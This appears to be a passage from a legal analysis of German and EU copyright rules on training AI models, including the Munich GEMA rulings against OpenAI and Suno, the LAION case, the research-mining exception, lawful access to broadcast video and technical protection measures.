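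The court then had to decide whether the model itself contained copies. German courts treat any physical fixation of a work as a copy if it can make the work perceptible to human senses, directly or with technical help. The judges reasoned that the model's parameters are physically stored data and that a user can make the lyrics perceptible on a screen by asking a simple question. OpenAI objected that nobody could point to a separate record in the model that held a song. The court did not require one. It compared the model with an MP3 file, which discards part of the sound and is still a copy, and with a type of JPEG image whose information is scattered throughout the file. For the same reason, it did not decide how memorisation works in detail.

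LG München I went further and held that difficulty in retrieving a work does not rule out copying, even if retrieval requires full access to the parameters. Raue takes the opposite view in a commentary that the judges cite. The court also described the lyrics as completely absorbed into the parameters, but it inferred this from outputs that were altered versions of the lyrics. This discrepancy probably doesn't change the result, because a recognisable part of a lyric can also infringe copyright.

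The court held that the mining exception did not cover the lyrics memorised in OpenAI's models. Following LG Hamburg, it treated data collection, training and use as separate phases, and it placed the mining in the training phase, where the software extracts information from the material. § 44b permits copies that prepare for this analysis, such as converting a work into another format or loading it into working memory. Memorised lyrics do not serve that purpose, because nobody analyses them further. OpenAI had also said that its models were not designed to reproduce training data, which made it hard to argue that it had made these copies for the purpose of mining.

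The judges also refused to extend the exception by analogy. They reasoned that it allows preparatory copying without payment because such copying does not affect rightholders' interest in exploiting their works, whereas a copy that a chatbot can reproduce does. They added that rightholders should not have to bear the risk of memorisation, because it comes entirely from the developers. They rejected a defence based on § 57 UrhG, which allows the use of a work as an insignificant accessory to something else. OpenAI could not rely on the research exception because it is not a research organisation.

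The judges' reasons are narrower than the headnote on copies made during training suggests. They held that the mining exceptions apply to training in principle, and excluded only the copies that remain in the model. The corpus copies were not in dispute. On this reading, the group may keep its recordings for training and load them into memory, and its legal risk begins if the finished model contains recognisable passages.

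In one sentence of the judgment, the court wrote that § 44b does not cover training with protected works if the state of the art offers no means of preventing memorisation. It also noted that researchers have no complete solution to models reproducing training data. Taken literally, the two statements together could put most large language models outside the exception, although the court had just said that the exception applies to them. The Munich Higher Regional Court will have to resolve this conflict on appeal (case 6 U 3662/25 e). Bavaria's online collection of judgments lists no decision yet.

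### GEMA v Suno and recordings from YouTube

The same court's second case involves material much closer to the group's. Suno, a US company, trained its music generator on millions of complete recordings. According to LG München I (2026), Suno extracted the disputed songs from YouTube and cut the audio into tiny pieces, which its software converted into numerical tokens describing features such as loudness and timbre. Suno also bypassed a YouTube measure against downloading, so the case raises questions of lawful access that would not arise for openly downloadable files.

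On 31 July 2026 the court ordered Suno to stop storing five songs and the refrain of "Mambo No. 5" as parameters in a model on German territory. At least in this court's view, a model can therefore contain a copy of a melody too. The court also barred Suno from copying these works for training in the United States. That part of the order concerns copying under another country's law, so it is of little help in deciding whether § 44b covers training in Germany.

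GEMA's staff and lawyers obtained the outputs by entering each song's original lyrics, its title and a musical style such as "70s, Disco", but no melody, harmony or rhythm. These prompts were less neutral than those in the OpenAI case, where the lawyers had entered little more than the titles. GEMA argued that the lyrics had barely restricted the generator, because words determine only which syllables a singer stresses.

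The number of attempts varied a great deal. GEMA entered the same prompt 176 times for "Atemlos durch die Nacht" and 124 times for "Big in Japan", but only four times for "Mambo No. 5". By its own account, it then chose the output that showed the infringement most strikingly. If a generator produces a recognisable version with probability *q* in each independent recording, the chance of getting at least one in *n* recordings is:

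$$P = 1-(1-q)^n$$

Suno makes two recordings per prompt. If each recording had a 1% chance of being a recognisable version of the song, 176 prompts would produce at least one such version about 97% of the time, and four prompts only about 8% of the time. The four prompts for "Mambo No. 5" are therefore better evidence that the generator reproduces the song readily. The 176 attempts at "Atemlos" are compatible with a model that reproduces the song often or almost never.

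### How easily must a work come out?

Whether those numbers matter depends on what counts as a copy. The Munich judges in the OpenAI case did not treat difficulty as a defence. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, expect US courts to take a functional approach and find that a model contains a copy of a work only if someone can extract it in a straightforward way. They call this outcome unsatisfying as policy. Lemley has represented AI companies in several copyright cases, though he was not working for any clients as of July 2026.

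*The Files are in the Computer* (Grimmelmann 2024) supports the Munich result but defines memorisation more strictly. A model has memorised a particular piece of training data only if a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of it can be reconstructed from the model. A song in a similar style would not meet this definition, and a heavily altered lyric might not either. The paper also distinguishes memorisation, which happens during training, from regurgitation, which happens when a model generates the near-exact copy. A filter that blocks song lyrics in a chatbot's answers therefore prevents regurgitation but does not remove the copy from the weights.

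On 4 November 2025, one week before the Munich decision, the High Court in London held in *Getty Images v Stability AI* that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an "infringing copy" under UK law because it did not store or reproduce Getty's photographs. This ruling conflicts with the Munich decision less directly than it may seem, because the London case depended on a UK rule about importing infringing copies. Getty also did not base its claim on recovering particular photographs from the weights, whereas GEMA could show the Munich judges the lyrics on a screen.

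Measurements suggest that neither judgment generalises to all models. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *How much do open-weight LLMs memorize specific books?*, tested models with downloadable weights on 200 books from a common training dataset. How much the models memorised varied greatly with model family, model size and book. In extreme cases, a model had memorised an entire book and could generate it almost word for word. Cooper and colleagues criticise the common practice of averaging over random samples of training data, because copyright protects specific works. A model with a low average rate may still have memorised an entire novel, and that novel's author would have a claim.

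### The Advocate General's view

*Like Company v Google*, the first reference on generative AI to reach the Court of Justice of the EU, arose when a Hungarian publisher objected to an unauthorised AI summary of an article about relocating dolphins (Verfassungsblog, 2025). Szpunar considers the questions about training hypothetical, and some of his answers are provisional, but they are the most authoritative indication so far of how the Court might read Article 4.

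His finding that training involves reproduction contradicts Bonadio's main argument. He discusses the copying before and during training separately from the trained model, and then interprets the exception by its text, context and purpose. According to the press release of the Court of Justice of the European Union, he concludes that the mining exception, as a rule, allows developers to use protected works to train a large language model. This conclusion applies only if developers have lawful access to the works and the rightholders have not validly reserved their rights.

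Szpunar also applies the three-step test and finds every step satisfied for language models: the exception is a special case, it does not conflict with normal exploitation, and it does not unreasonably prejudice rightholders. Dornis and Lucchi concluded the opposite about generative uses. If the judges adopted Szpunar's view, the argument from market dilution would lose most of its force against Article 4, although a court could still consider competition when deciding whether an output infringes.

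Szpunar would let a chatbot retell the facts in an article. In his view, an answer may infringe the publisher's right if it recognisably reuses the article's form of expression, to the point that the reader no longer needs the original. He deals with substitution mainly in the output, where users can see it. According to KIberblick, he also addresses the complaint that rightholders cannot check whether developers respect their reservations. He points to the AI Act, which requires providers of large models to publish a summary of their training data. A summary will often be too general to show whether a particular documentary was in the corpus, so the requirement helps a broadcaster with a whole catalogue more than it helps a single filmmaker.

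His opinion is compatible with the narrower reading of the Munich judgment because "as a rule" allows exceptions. A court could accept that Article 4 covers the copies made for training but refuse to extend it to lyrics that a finished model can reproduce. Germany's lower courts might well take that position if the Court of Justice does not answer the training questions.

*Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling* (Mezei, Kretschmer and colleagues, 2026), written by an independent group of academics, acknowledges that the case could define the conditions of AI training across the EU and urges the Court to be cautious. That is good advice, because little is known about whether Google trained on this publisher's articles, and a ruling on training would be more useful in a case with evidence about it.

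### Is a speech recogniser different?

The group's recogniser turns sound into text. It does not write new narration or compose film music, so most of the argument about generative AI does not apply well to it. *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, a guest post on IPKat, argues that mining includes copying data while developing an algorithm that estimates the probability of "instances or class labels". A class label is a category such as "German" or "music". On this definition, a program that sorts clips by language clearly counts as mining, and a recogniser that assigns words to sounds is a similar case. The post would also excuse unintended memorisation as incidental inclusion, a defence similar to the one the Munich court rejected under § 57.

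The training formula helps explain the difference. A recogniser learning to produce the narrator's sentence has the audio of that sentence, so it can succeed by learning how German sounds correspond to German words. A language model continuing a lyric has only the earlier words, so memorising the exact words works well for a text that many websites repeat.

Size also limits how much of the recordings the weights could hold. Suppose the recogniser has 250 million weights of two bytes each, or 500 megabytes in total. Divided over 6,000 hours, that is about 23 bytes per second of sound, compared with 32,000 in the original 16-bit files, so the model could contain only a small fraction of the recordings in intelligible form. This argument does not rule out memorisation of the narration as text. At 150 words a minute, 6,000 hours contain 54 million words, which take up perhaps 380 megabytes as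 plain text. That is less than the size of the weights, though the recogniser needs them for other things too and has not necessarily memorised the scripts.

Speech recognisers sometimes produce text that nobody spoke. Users of OpenAI's Whisper have reported that it fills silent stretches of German audio with subtitle credits, including one that names the public broadcaster ZDF. A credit line is too short and ordinary to be protected by copyright, but it shows that a recogniser can retain wording from its training data. It probably retains these credits because they appear there so often. LG München I mentioned repetition in the training data as a suspected cause of memorisation, and broadcasters repeat a lot of material, including opening titles, station announcements, trailers and whole programmes that a channel shows again every summer.

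| Model trained on the recordings | What it produces | What memorisation would look like |
|---|---|---|
| Language classifier | A label such as "German" | Hardly possible to observe in the output |
| Speech recogniser | A transcript of the sound it receives | Narration that continues after the sound has stopped |
| Speech synthesiser | New speech from a text | A recorded performance that returns recognisably |
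| Video generator | New pictures and sound | Recognisable shots or passages of music |

The group can reduce the risk by removing duplicate passages before training. It can then test the model by playing the first half of a narrated sentence followed by silence, and checking whether the transcript continues with the second half. It should run the same test on programmes outside the corpus, because a model can complete stock phrases such as "Good evening, ladies and gentlemen" without having memorised a particular programme. If the recogniser completes sentences from the training programmes much more often, it has probably memorised some of them. This test matters even for a university. The Munich court rejected OpenAI's reliance on § 60d because of the kind of organisation OpenAI is, but its reasoning about purpose would also apply to researchers, since a memorised script does not serve their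 analysis either.

Competition is a smaller problem for the recogniser, because its transcripts don't replace watching a documentary. But the group trains it on subtitles, and it may compete with people who write subtitles for a living. A subtitle may itself be a protected work if the subtitler translated or condensed the narration creatively, and a good recogniser could shrink the market for such work. If courts rejected Szpunar's view and accepted market dilution at the second step of the three-step test, subtitlers would have a better claim against the group than the film's director would.

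A group that downloaded the same recordings to train a synthetic voice would be in a much weaker position than one training a recogniser. It would be training a generator whose outputs could compete directly with the narrator, and a recognisable performance might remain in the weights.

### Proposals to change the rule

EU politicians are divided on whether the rule should stay as it is. CEPA, a Washington think tank, reports that the European Parliament has been exploring whether to make AI developers license copyrighted content. Henna Virkkunen, an Executive Vice-President of the Commission, has insisted that AI training benefits from the mining exemption under both the Copyright Directive and the AI Act. The exemption comes from the Directive alone, though the AI Act presupposes it.

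Article 30 of the Directive requires the Commission to review it no earlier than 7 June 2026, report the main findings and propose amendments if needed. The Munich judges mentioned another possible reform that lawyers are discussing, a new exception that would permit training in which memorisation occurs but require payment to authors. They added that this is not current law. Such an exception could give a university legal certainty about memorised passages in return for a fee.

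## Who may rely on the research exception?

Only research organisations, cultural heritage institutions and individual researchers can use § 60d UrhG to mine programmes despite a broadcaster's reservation, and only when they copy for scientific research. A university that mines videos to plan an advertising campaign has to use § 44b like anyone else.

### Research organisations

Under § 60d(2), research organisations are universities, research institutes and other bodies that conduct scientific research, provided they either pursue non-commercial purposes, reinvest all their profits in scientific research, or act in the public interest under a state-recognised mission.

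A German public university easily passes the last test because it has both public funding and provisions in national law, which recital 12 of the DSM Directive lists as signs of a public mission. It therefore remains a research organisation even if some of its institutes earn money. Bodies without a public mission can rely on the reinvested-profits test instead. An institute that sells acoustic measurements to carmakers passes that test if it spends its whole surplus on research, but not if it pays its owners even a small dividend.

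Following recital 42 of the InfoSoc Directive, LG Hamburg looked only at the activity in dispute to decide whether LAION's purposes were non-commercial, and disregarded how LAION was organised and funded. It found that they were, because LAION gave the dataset away and nothing suggested that it was developing a commercial product of its own. This approach is generous because § 60d(2) refers to the purposes the body pursues, and a body with mainly commercial purposes can still give one dataset away.

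The Directive's *General Provisions* define research organisations in Article 2(1), and the German version differs in several places.

| | § 60d UrhG | DSM Directive |
|---|---|---|
| Role of research | The body conducts research | Research, or teaching that includes research, is the body's primary goal |
| Finances or mission | Non-commercial purposes, all profits reinvested in research, or a state-recognised public mission | Not-for-profit research, all profits reinvested in it, or a public-interest mission recognised by a member state |
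| Individual researchers | Included if their aims are non-commercial | Included only if attached to an eligible institution |
| Company influence | Excludes a body if a partner company has decisive influence and preferential access to results | Requires that no company with decisive influence can enjoy preferential access |

The Directive's primary-goal requirement could exclude bodies that do research on the side, such as a consumer association that occasionally studies television advertising. German courts must interpret § 60d in line with the Directive as far as they can, so they may apply this requirement even though the German text omits it. Lexxion's *Research Organisations, their Primary Objectives and their Shareholders* reports that the Court of Justice of the EU called the primary goal the "key criterion" in a very similar definition in state-aid law. That ruling does not settle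 the meaning of the copyright definition, but a court would probably consult it.

Quintais (2025), in *What Is a ‘Research Organisation’ and Why It Matters*, warns that the Directive's definition is so complex that member states may implement it differently. He wants courts to treat "research organisation" as an autonomous concept of EU law, with the same meaning in every member state. LAION would probably qualify under a uniform definition because its statutes commit it to research, but German bodies with looser links to research might not.

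### Heritage institutions and individual researchers

§ 60d(3) also covers libraries and museums that are open to the public, archives, and institutions that look after film or sound heritage. They do not have to pass the three tests, but they must be mining for research. For example, a film archive may train a recogniser to study how newsreel narrators spoke in the 1930s. If it trains one only to make its footage easier to sell, it needs another legal basis.

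The same subsection covers individual researchers with non-commercial aims. Article 3 of the Directive does not mention them, although recital 14 includes people attached to a research organisation or heritage institution, such as a university's doctoral students. The German exception also covers, for example, a retired phonetician who collects regional news programmes at home to study dialects. JUSLINE's *§ 42h UrhG Text- und Data-Mining* reproduces a similar Austrian rule.

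Germany can probably go further than Article 3 and cover individual researchers because Article 5(3)(a) of the InfoSoc Directive has long allowed member states to make exceptions for non-commercial research, and the DSM Directive preserves that option. This would also explain why individual researchers have no alternative to the non-commercial test. A freelance developer who intends to sell the finished recogniser cannot rely on § 60d by promising to reinvest the profits in research.

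Text+'s *Decision support regarding the text and data mining exception*, a publicly funded guide for researchers, distinguishes between users acting for an institution and those working independently. The university group should make this distinction for each person who runs the script. A staff member who runs it for the project acts for the university, but has to qualify as an individual when using it to build a private collection at weekends.

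### What counts as scientific research

According to Wolters Kluwer's *Mission without definition no more?*, EU directives have used the term "scientific research" since at least 1992, but none clearly defines it. The Open Data Directive of 2019 has a chapter on research data but does not define research.

LG Hamburg followed German legal commentaries in defining research as the methodical and systematic pursuit of new knowledge. This definition does not require the research to succeed, so the group's copying would still be for research if its recogniser turned out worse than existing ones. Preliminary steps such as data collection also count as research if they are meant to lead to knowledge later.

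Under this definition, the project qualifies if the group is investigating a question, such as whether training on regional programmes reduces errors in recognising dialects. Using a finished speech recogniser to subtitle lecture videos would not qualify, because the aim is not to learn anything new.

The harder question in the LAION case was whether creating a dataset counts as research if other people will do most of the research with it. Kneschke asked how a collection that LAION supplied to companies could be research. He also pointed out that LAION's statutes gave its purpose as the "promotion of research", which is not necessarily research. A company that makes microscopes also promotes research, but that does not make it a research institute.

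LG Hamburg held that creating the dataset was a fundamental step towards gaining knowledge later. Because LAION had undisputedly published the dataset free of charge, making it available to researchers working on neural networks, the court inferred that LAION had created it for this purpose. It therefore did not need to decide whether LAION also developed its own models.

Free publication alone is weak evidence that a dataset is research. Anything free on the internet is available to researchers, so almost every open dataset would count as research on that basis. LAION had better evidence in a paper about the dataset, which it published in September 2022. By LAION's count, other scientific works had cited the paper 1,403 times by April 2024. LAION also argued that its published method allowed other researchers to check and build on its work.

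The Hanseatisches Oberlandesgericht took a more careful approach on appeal and considered the project as a whole. It found a methodical and verifiable procedure aimed at gaining knowledge later, which it classed as applied research. According to Freshfields' *AI Training & Copyright Part 2*, the judges added that the later use of the dataset for AI training is also scientific research. If the Federal Court of Justice confirms this approach in the pending appeal, a group will need to be able to show its method. It could do so by publishing a record of why it chose particular programmes, how it set the limit for subtitle errors and which clips it discarded.

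The word "verifiable" does not completely remove the objection, because a commercial data supplier can document its work just as thoroughly. The financial test in § 60d(2) is the main thing that separates LAION from such a supplier. Because the courts read "research" broadly, that test and the rule on company influence matter more.

### Company influence and the evidence about LAION

Under § 60d(2), a research organisation that works with a private company loses the exception only if the company has both decisive influence (*bestimmender Einfluss*) over it and preferential access to its results. The official English translation understates the first condition by referring only to a certain degree of influence.

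Kneschke tried to prove this by arguing that one company had financed the dataset, citing an interview with its founder, and that the company's employees held important positions at LAION. One of LAION's co-founders was the company's "Head of Machine Learning Operations", and another LAION member worked there as a "Research Scientist". LAION replied that the company had lent it computing resources in its early days but had given it no money and received no preferential access. It added that neither the company nor its legal representatives belonged to the association, and that LAION's volunteers had to earn a living elsewhere.

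The other piece of evidence was a chat from 28 September 2021. According to Kneschke, a co-founder of LAION had urged colleagues to hurry because an employee of an AI company had provided $5,000. The co-founder allegedly suggested giving this person the data even if LAION could not yet release it publicly.

LG Hamburg found neither argument sufficient. Two members' jobs did not show that their employer had decisive influence over LAION's research, and Kneschke had not claimed that the employer had preferential access to the dataset. He had said only that it trained its service on the dataset, which anyone could do after publication. The chat might have shown an offer of early access, but Kneschke had not shown that the company behind the $5,000 controlled LAION. The court left open whether an unfulfilled offer of early access could count as preferential access.

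The court also held that the claimant must prove both the company's influence and its preferential access to the results. This is hard for a photographer or broadcaster, who normally cannot see the contract between a laboratory and its sponsor. The judges relied on the German wording, which treats company influence as an exception to the privilege. Article 2(1) of the Directive instead makes the absence of preferential access part of the definition of a research organisation, so there is a reasonable argument that the organisation should have to prove that absence under EU law. Under the Directive, it may also be enough to exclude an organisation that a controlling company *could* obtain the results first, since recital 12 refers to control that "could result in preferential access".

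The appeal court agreed that commercial use of LAION's dataset made no difference, because no private company had decisive influence over LAION. LG Hamburg had added that commercial companies also do research, although § 60d does not cover them.

### Could companies use research bodies to avoid reservations?

A company that cannot copy reserved programmes itself has a reason to support a research body that can. The company can benefit without controlling the body, as long as the body publishes something useful to the company.

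LAION's dataset gave companies only a limited advantage, because those that wanted to train on the linked images had to download them themselves and respect any reservations. The university group's recordings are also of little direct use to companies, because § 60d(4) does not allow the group to pass on copies for commercial purposes.

A trained model is different because, if the university publishes its speech recogniser, a company can build it into a product without copying any programmes. The company then benefits from the broadcaster's archive, even though the broadcaster's reservation would have stopped it from training the same recogniser itself. Recital 17 assumes that research mining causes only minimal harm, which is less convincing when research bodies routinely produce models for industry. But recital 11 expressly supports public-private partnerships, so it would be difficult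 for a court to treat commercial benefit alone as abuse. The objection is therefore stronger as an argument for changing the law than as an argument about how to apply it.

The AI Act may close part of the gap. Quintais argues that research organisations mining under Article 3 are largely exempt from the Act's obligations, but that the exemption does not cover every later commercial use. If someone fine-tunes a scientific model and sells it, or places a model built for research on the market, the obligations need separate assessment. However, the Act's copyright obligations apply only to providers of general-purpose AI models, and a recogniser that only transcribes German speech is unlikely to be such a model.

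### Borderline cases

A start-up developing a subtitle service will normally have to use the general exception. Even if it does excellent research and makes no profit for years, it does not meet the reinvestment test if investors expect a share of later profits. Publishing a free dataset does not help if the dataset is meant to support the service, because LG Hamburg checked whether LAION was developing a commercial offering of its own.

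Staff at a commercial company's laboratory may publish at the same conferences as the university group, and LG Hamburg would call their work research. But Raue assigns data-driven research in companies to Article 4. A separately organised foundation might qualify for the research exception if it reinvests all its profits in research and the company has no privileged access to the results.

A university does not lose its status as a research organisation by entering a public-private partnership. But if the partners set up a joint institute in which a carmaker holds 60% of the shares and receives all results six months before publication, the institute cannot use § 60d, because the carmaker has both control as a shareholder and preferential access to the results. If the partners remove the early access, the German exclusion no longer applies, but the institute must still pass one of the three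 tests.

Whether a doctoral student employed in industry may rely on the exception depends on whose project the copying serves. If the student downloads recordings for a thesis at the university, recital 14 covers the student as a person attached to the university. A salary from a company should not change this, since LG Hamburg disregarded funding and the other jobs of LAION's members. Copies of the same recordings made for the employer's product are commercial, even if the thesis describes them.

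It is unclear whether a public broadcaster's research unit qualifies. The broadcaster has a public mission and the unit conducts research, so the German wording arguably covers it. But the Directive requires the primary goal to be research or teaching, and a broadcaster's is to make programmes. The unit has a better case if it is a separate institute, or if it works through the broadcaster's archive, since recital 13 counts public broadcasters' archives as heritage institutions. A commercial channel's product team can make no comparable argument.

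Volunteer collectives can qualify, as LAION did. Freshfields report that the appeal court classed it as an "other institution" conducting research. Kneschke had disputed that LAION was already registered as an association when it copied his photograph, and LG Hamburg allowed the defence without discussing the point. A loose group in a chat room is still less certain to qualify, since it may not be an institution at all. Each member could rely on the rule for individual researchers, but only if that member's aims are non-commercial.

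### The company that lends the computers

Recital 11 expressly allows research organisations to rely on private partners to carry out the mining, including by using the partners' technological tools. The university group may therefore use the computing power its partner provides. If the company receives only a mention in the published paper, its contribution does not threaten the university's status.

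Suppose the contract also gives the company the finished recogniser three months before everyone else. This is preferential access, but the exclusion in § 60d(2) also requires decisive influence over the research organisation. A company that supports one project hardly controls a university with thousands of staff, so on this wording the group would remain protected.

Relying too heavily on that would be unwise. When LG Hamburg assessed the employment links, it asked whether the company had decisive influence over LAION's *research work*. A court that applied this idea to a single project might object if the company chose the programmes, could veto publication and received the model first. The group can avoid the problem by keeping these decisions at the university and releasing the model to the company and the public on the same day.

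The contract should also specify what happens to the recordings on the company's machines. While the company processes them for the university's project, it acts as the kind of private partner that recital 11 describes. If it keeps copies to improve its own speech product, it is copying for itself and must meet the conditions of § 44b, which include respecting any reservation by the broadcaster. The safest arrangement is for the company to provide the machines while only the university's staff can open the files.

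## When is access to a video lawful?

A university that qualifies for the research exception still needs lawful access to the recordings. Article 3 of the DSM Directive covers works to which the research organisation has lawful access, and Article 4, as Szpunar quotes it, covers "lawfully accessible works". German law sets out the condition in § 44b(2) UrhG, and § 60d(1) adopts it by reference. A group without lawful access therefore cannot rely on either exception.

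The Directive does not define lawful access, but recital 14 gives examples. A university has lawful access to recordings published under an open-access policy, such as lectures with a Creative Commons licence, and to services for which it has a contract, such as a subscription. People attached to the university have lawful access too if its subscription covers them. The recital also covers access through "other lawful means" and access to content that is freely available online. Courts have little other guidance. Synodinou (2025), in *Navigating User Lawfulness in European Copyright Law*, observes that EU copyright law uses several similar terms, such as the "lawful user" of a database, without a clear concept behind them.

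### Access without the rightholder's permission

The European Copyright Society's *The concept of lawful access and its implications for user freedoms* argues that access can be lawful without the rightholder's permission. It considers access clearly lawful where the law itself allows the activity, for instance under another exception. It rejects a permission requirement as circular. An exception exists for uses that the rightholder has not authorised, so it would be worthless if miners needed authorisation to rely on it.

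The Hamburg appeal court also did not require permission in the LAION case. According to CEPIC, the judges treated Kneschke's photograph as lawfully accessible because it was available online. The Regional Court must have accepted this too, since it relied on § 60d to dismiss the claim, and § 60d also requires lawful access.

The appeal court considered the photo agency's ban on automated programs only as a possible reservation of rights. This helps researchers, because if one sentence in a website's terms could make access unlawful, a broadcaster could use it to stop research mining, even though rightholders cannot opt out of the research exception. A contract might still limit access for a company that relies on § 44b.

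The ruling does not make it lawful to access material that the agency had restricted. A court would probably have decided differently if LAION had obtained the full-size image without paying for it. Likewise, a free trailer does not give anyone lawful access to the film.

Szpunar would also set limits. According to KIberblick, he says that developers may not collect training material from manifestly illegal sources, such as pirate sites and shadow libraries (large unauthorised collections of books and papers), or circumvent technical protection measures. According to the CJEU's *Comunicado de prensa n.º 155/26* (2026), he regards access as unlawful if a chatbot gets around effective technical measures, such as a paywall, that restrict access to an article or its extraction. Extraction matters for video because a platform may let everyone watch a clip while trying to stop them from saving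 it. Szpunar was discussing the general exception, but a university should not expect more lenient treatment, since Article 3 also requires lawful access.

### How broadcasters and platforms offer video

| How the video is offered | Does the group have lawful access? | Condition or doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Open media library | Yes | None, if anyone can watch the programme |
| Programme whose online period has expired | Only by another lawful route | A download from before the expiry remains usable |
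| Stream restricted to Germany | Yes, from within Germany | Getting around the block is risky |
| Free service with a login | Yes, with an account of its own | It must not borrow someone else's account |
| Paid service | Yes, if a subscription covers the university | Copy protection may still prevent downloads |
| Recording taken off air | Yes, if the group may receive the channel | Encrypted channels need a subscription |
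| Clip uploaded without the owner's consent | Doubtful | It may depend on what the group knew |

German public broadcasters take many programmes offline after a set period. If the group downloads the river documentary on its last day in the media library, access is lawful, because the condition applies at the time of copying. The later expiry should not affect the working copies that the software makes during training, since the group is then reading from its own lawful copy.

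Sometimes a video file stays on the server after the broadcaster has removed the programme's page. The file has no access controls, but the broadcaster no longer offers it to the public, so "freely available online" describes it poorly. A research group would do better to ask the broadcaster's archive for a copy or wait for a repeat.

Broadcasters often restrict films and sport to Germany because their own licences cover only Germany. The university's computers are inside the permitted area, but its partners' are not. Advocate General Rantos considered this kind of geo-blocking in a dispute over an online edition of Anne Frank's manuscripts, which its publishers had blocked in the Netherlands because of copyright there. Mondaq's *Anne Frank Fonds case AG opinion on copyright territoriality and borderless technology* reports that he described geo-blocking as an acknowledged measure for protecting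 copyright. According to Lewis Silkin's *Geo-blocking, VPNs and copyright* (2026), he would judge whether a block is effective by all the circumstances, including how easily users can get around it with a VPN, a service that can make them appear to be in another country.

He considered whether a website's publisher is responsible for visitors from a blocked country, not whether those visitors break the law. A partner who gets around an effective block may well be circumventing a protection measure. It is safer for the German university to download the stream itself and share it only as far as § 60d(4) allows.

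Lawful access to a paid service depends largely on who holds the subscription. Malte Stieper, a copyright professor in Halle, notes in *Die Verwendung von Bibliotheksbeständen für das Training generativer KI* that many library licences expressly exclude text and data mining. A university whose film archive licence contained such an exclusion would still have lawful access, because § 60g(1) UrhG prevents the rightholder from relying on the exclusion against research mining. An employee's private streaming subscription is a weaker basis, because Recital 14 refers to contracts with research organisations and Article 3 requires the organisation itself to have access. The employee might qualify as an individual researcher under § 60d(3), but only for a project of their own.

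The group can also lawfully record a free-to-air channel for its project, whether or not the programmes ever appear online. It can use older tapes too, because Stieper (2025), in the legal opinion on which his article is based, includes the digitisation of analogue material among the copying that § 60d permits. Tapes that other people recorded at home are less suitable. § 53(6) UrhG forbids them to distribute their private copies, so donated tapes may not be a lawful source.

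### Clips uploaded without the owner's consent

Free availability online is not enough to make access to a video lawful. If it were, anyone could lawfully mine pirated films that strangers had uploaded to video platforms, and the word "lawful" in the two exceptions would have almost no effect.

The Court of Justice held in *ACI Adam* (2014) that the private copying exception does not cover copies made from unlawful sources. If the Court applied this to mining, the group would infringe copyright with every unauthorised clip it copied, even if it could not have known that the uploader had no permission. The European Copyright Society is concerned that courts could use such decisions to equate lawful access with authorisation. It recommends that courts consider what the user knew and not require research organisations to make disproportionate checks of their sources.

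Szpunar's word "manifestly" supports a similar standard, and German law already applies one to private copying. § 53(1) UrhG excludes a source only if it was *obviously* unlawful to produce it or put it online. The same standard would suit research mining, because a university cannot carry out the checks that the strict alternative would require. If the 1,000 hours from the platform consist of 6,000 ten-minute clips, checking each clip for five minutes would take 500 hours, and the reviewers would still not know which uploaders had a licence. Even a chart hit in the background is weak evidence of infringement, since large platforms have their own licences with music rightholders.

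Even under a knowledge standard, the group would have to take care. It should exclude complete television episodes and cinema films uploaded by accounts with no visible connection to the producer. It should also delete a clip if it learns that the platform has removed it after a copyright complaint, because it would then be making any further copies knowingly. Even with these checks, some risk remains until the Court of Justice decides the point.

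### Researchers must ask for the key

§ 95a(1) UrhG forbids people to circumvent effective technical measures without the rightholder's consent if they know, or ought to know, that this lets them access or use a protected work. Under § 95a(2), a measure is effective if it controls the use of a work through, for example, encryption, access control or copy protection, even if it can be broken. § 95a(3) also bans the distribution of certain circumvention tools. Under § 108b, deliberate circumvention can be a criminal offence unless it is exclusively for private use, which does not include a university project.

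Researchers are not exempt from the ban on circumventing copy protection. They have to rely instead on § 95b(1), which requires rightholders to supply the means of using certain exceptions. These include the exceptions for text and data mining (§ 44b and § 60d), teaching, libraries, disabled people and court proceedings. Rightholders owe this duty only to people with lawful access, so a university can demand an unprotected copy of a film to which it subscribes, but it cannot use § 95b to get the subscription for free.

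This arrangement comes from Article 7(2) of the DSM Directive, which applies parts of Article 6(4) of the InfoSoc Directive to mining. Rightholders should first voluntarily give beneficiaries the means to use the exception, and if they do not, the member state must ensure that they do. These provisions do not allow beneficiaries to remove the protection themselves. The practical reason is that a rightholder can give a copy to one laboratory under suitable security conditions, whereas a circumvention tool works for anyone who has it.

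The fourth subparagraph of Article 6(4) exempts rightholders from this duty when they offer works on demand under agreed contract terms, as streaming services do. Article 7(2) does not apply that exemption to mining, so § 95b(3) UrhG keeps the duty in force for on-demand services under both mining exceptions. For § 60d, however, it does so only for the benefit of research organisations and heritage institutions. An individual researcher, such as a retired phonetician collecting dialect recordings, therefore cannot invoke § 60d to demand an unprotected copy from a streaming service.

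If the rightholder refuses, the university can sue under § 95b(2). The provision sets no deadline for an answer, and a lawsuit could take a year, which may be too long for a project with three years of funding. If associations of rightholders and users have agreed on a suitable method, the law presumes it is sufficient. Such an agreement would help much more than individual claims, since 6,000 hours of video can involve hundreds of producers.

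On a platform, it is also unclear whom the group should ask. § 95b applies to rightholders who use technical measures, but the platform decides how to protect its streams, often for videos in which it holds no rights. Someone who uploads a cycling video has probably never thought about copy protection and could not switch off the platform's measure. The platform can reply that it is not the rightholder. A court could treat the uploader as using the measure through the platform, but the uploader still could not provide an unprotected stream. The uploader could solve the problem by supplying the original file, if they still have it.

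Creative Commons' *Key Issues* (2026), a submission to the European Commission dated 19 October, calls for a mandatory research exception that neither contracts nor technical protection measures can override. Article 7(1) already prevents contracts from overriding the exception for research mining. The proposal would change the law on technical measures if it allowed researchers to act without waiting for the rightholder.

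### The litigation over youtube-dl

The main German dispute over a video platform's technical protection concerns youtube-dl, open-source software that saves videos from YouTube and many other sites. In early 2022 the German branches of Sony, Universal and Warner sued Uberspace, a small company that hosted the project's website. Uberspace did not store the software itself. The website only linked to it on GitHub, a platform for program code.

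On 31 March 2023 the Hamburg Regional Court ordered Uberspace to stop hosting the site. According to heise online's *OLG Hamburg*, Uberspace complied that August, after the record companies had deposited €20,000 as security. The court also found Uberspace's owner, Jonas Pasche, liable in principle to pay damages for unauthorised downloads by users who had obtained the software through the site.

The dispute was about whether YouTube protects its streams. YouTube uses a "rolling cipher", which mainly conceals where a video file is stored. *Music Industry v. Uberspace*, published by GFF, a civil-rights organisation that supported the host, argues that this does not protect the streams. Unlike encryption, the mechanism has no secret key, and YouTube openly gives every browser the information it needs to fetch the video.

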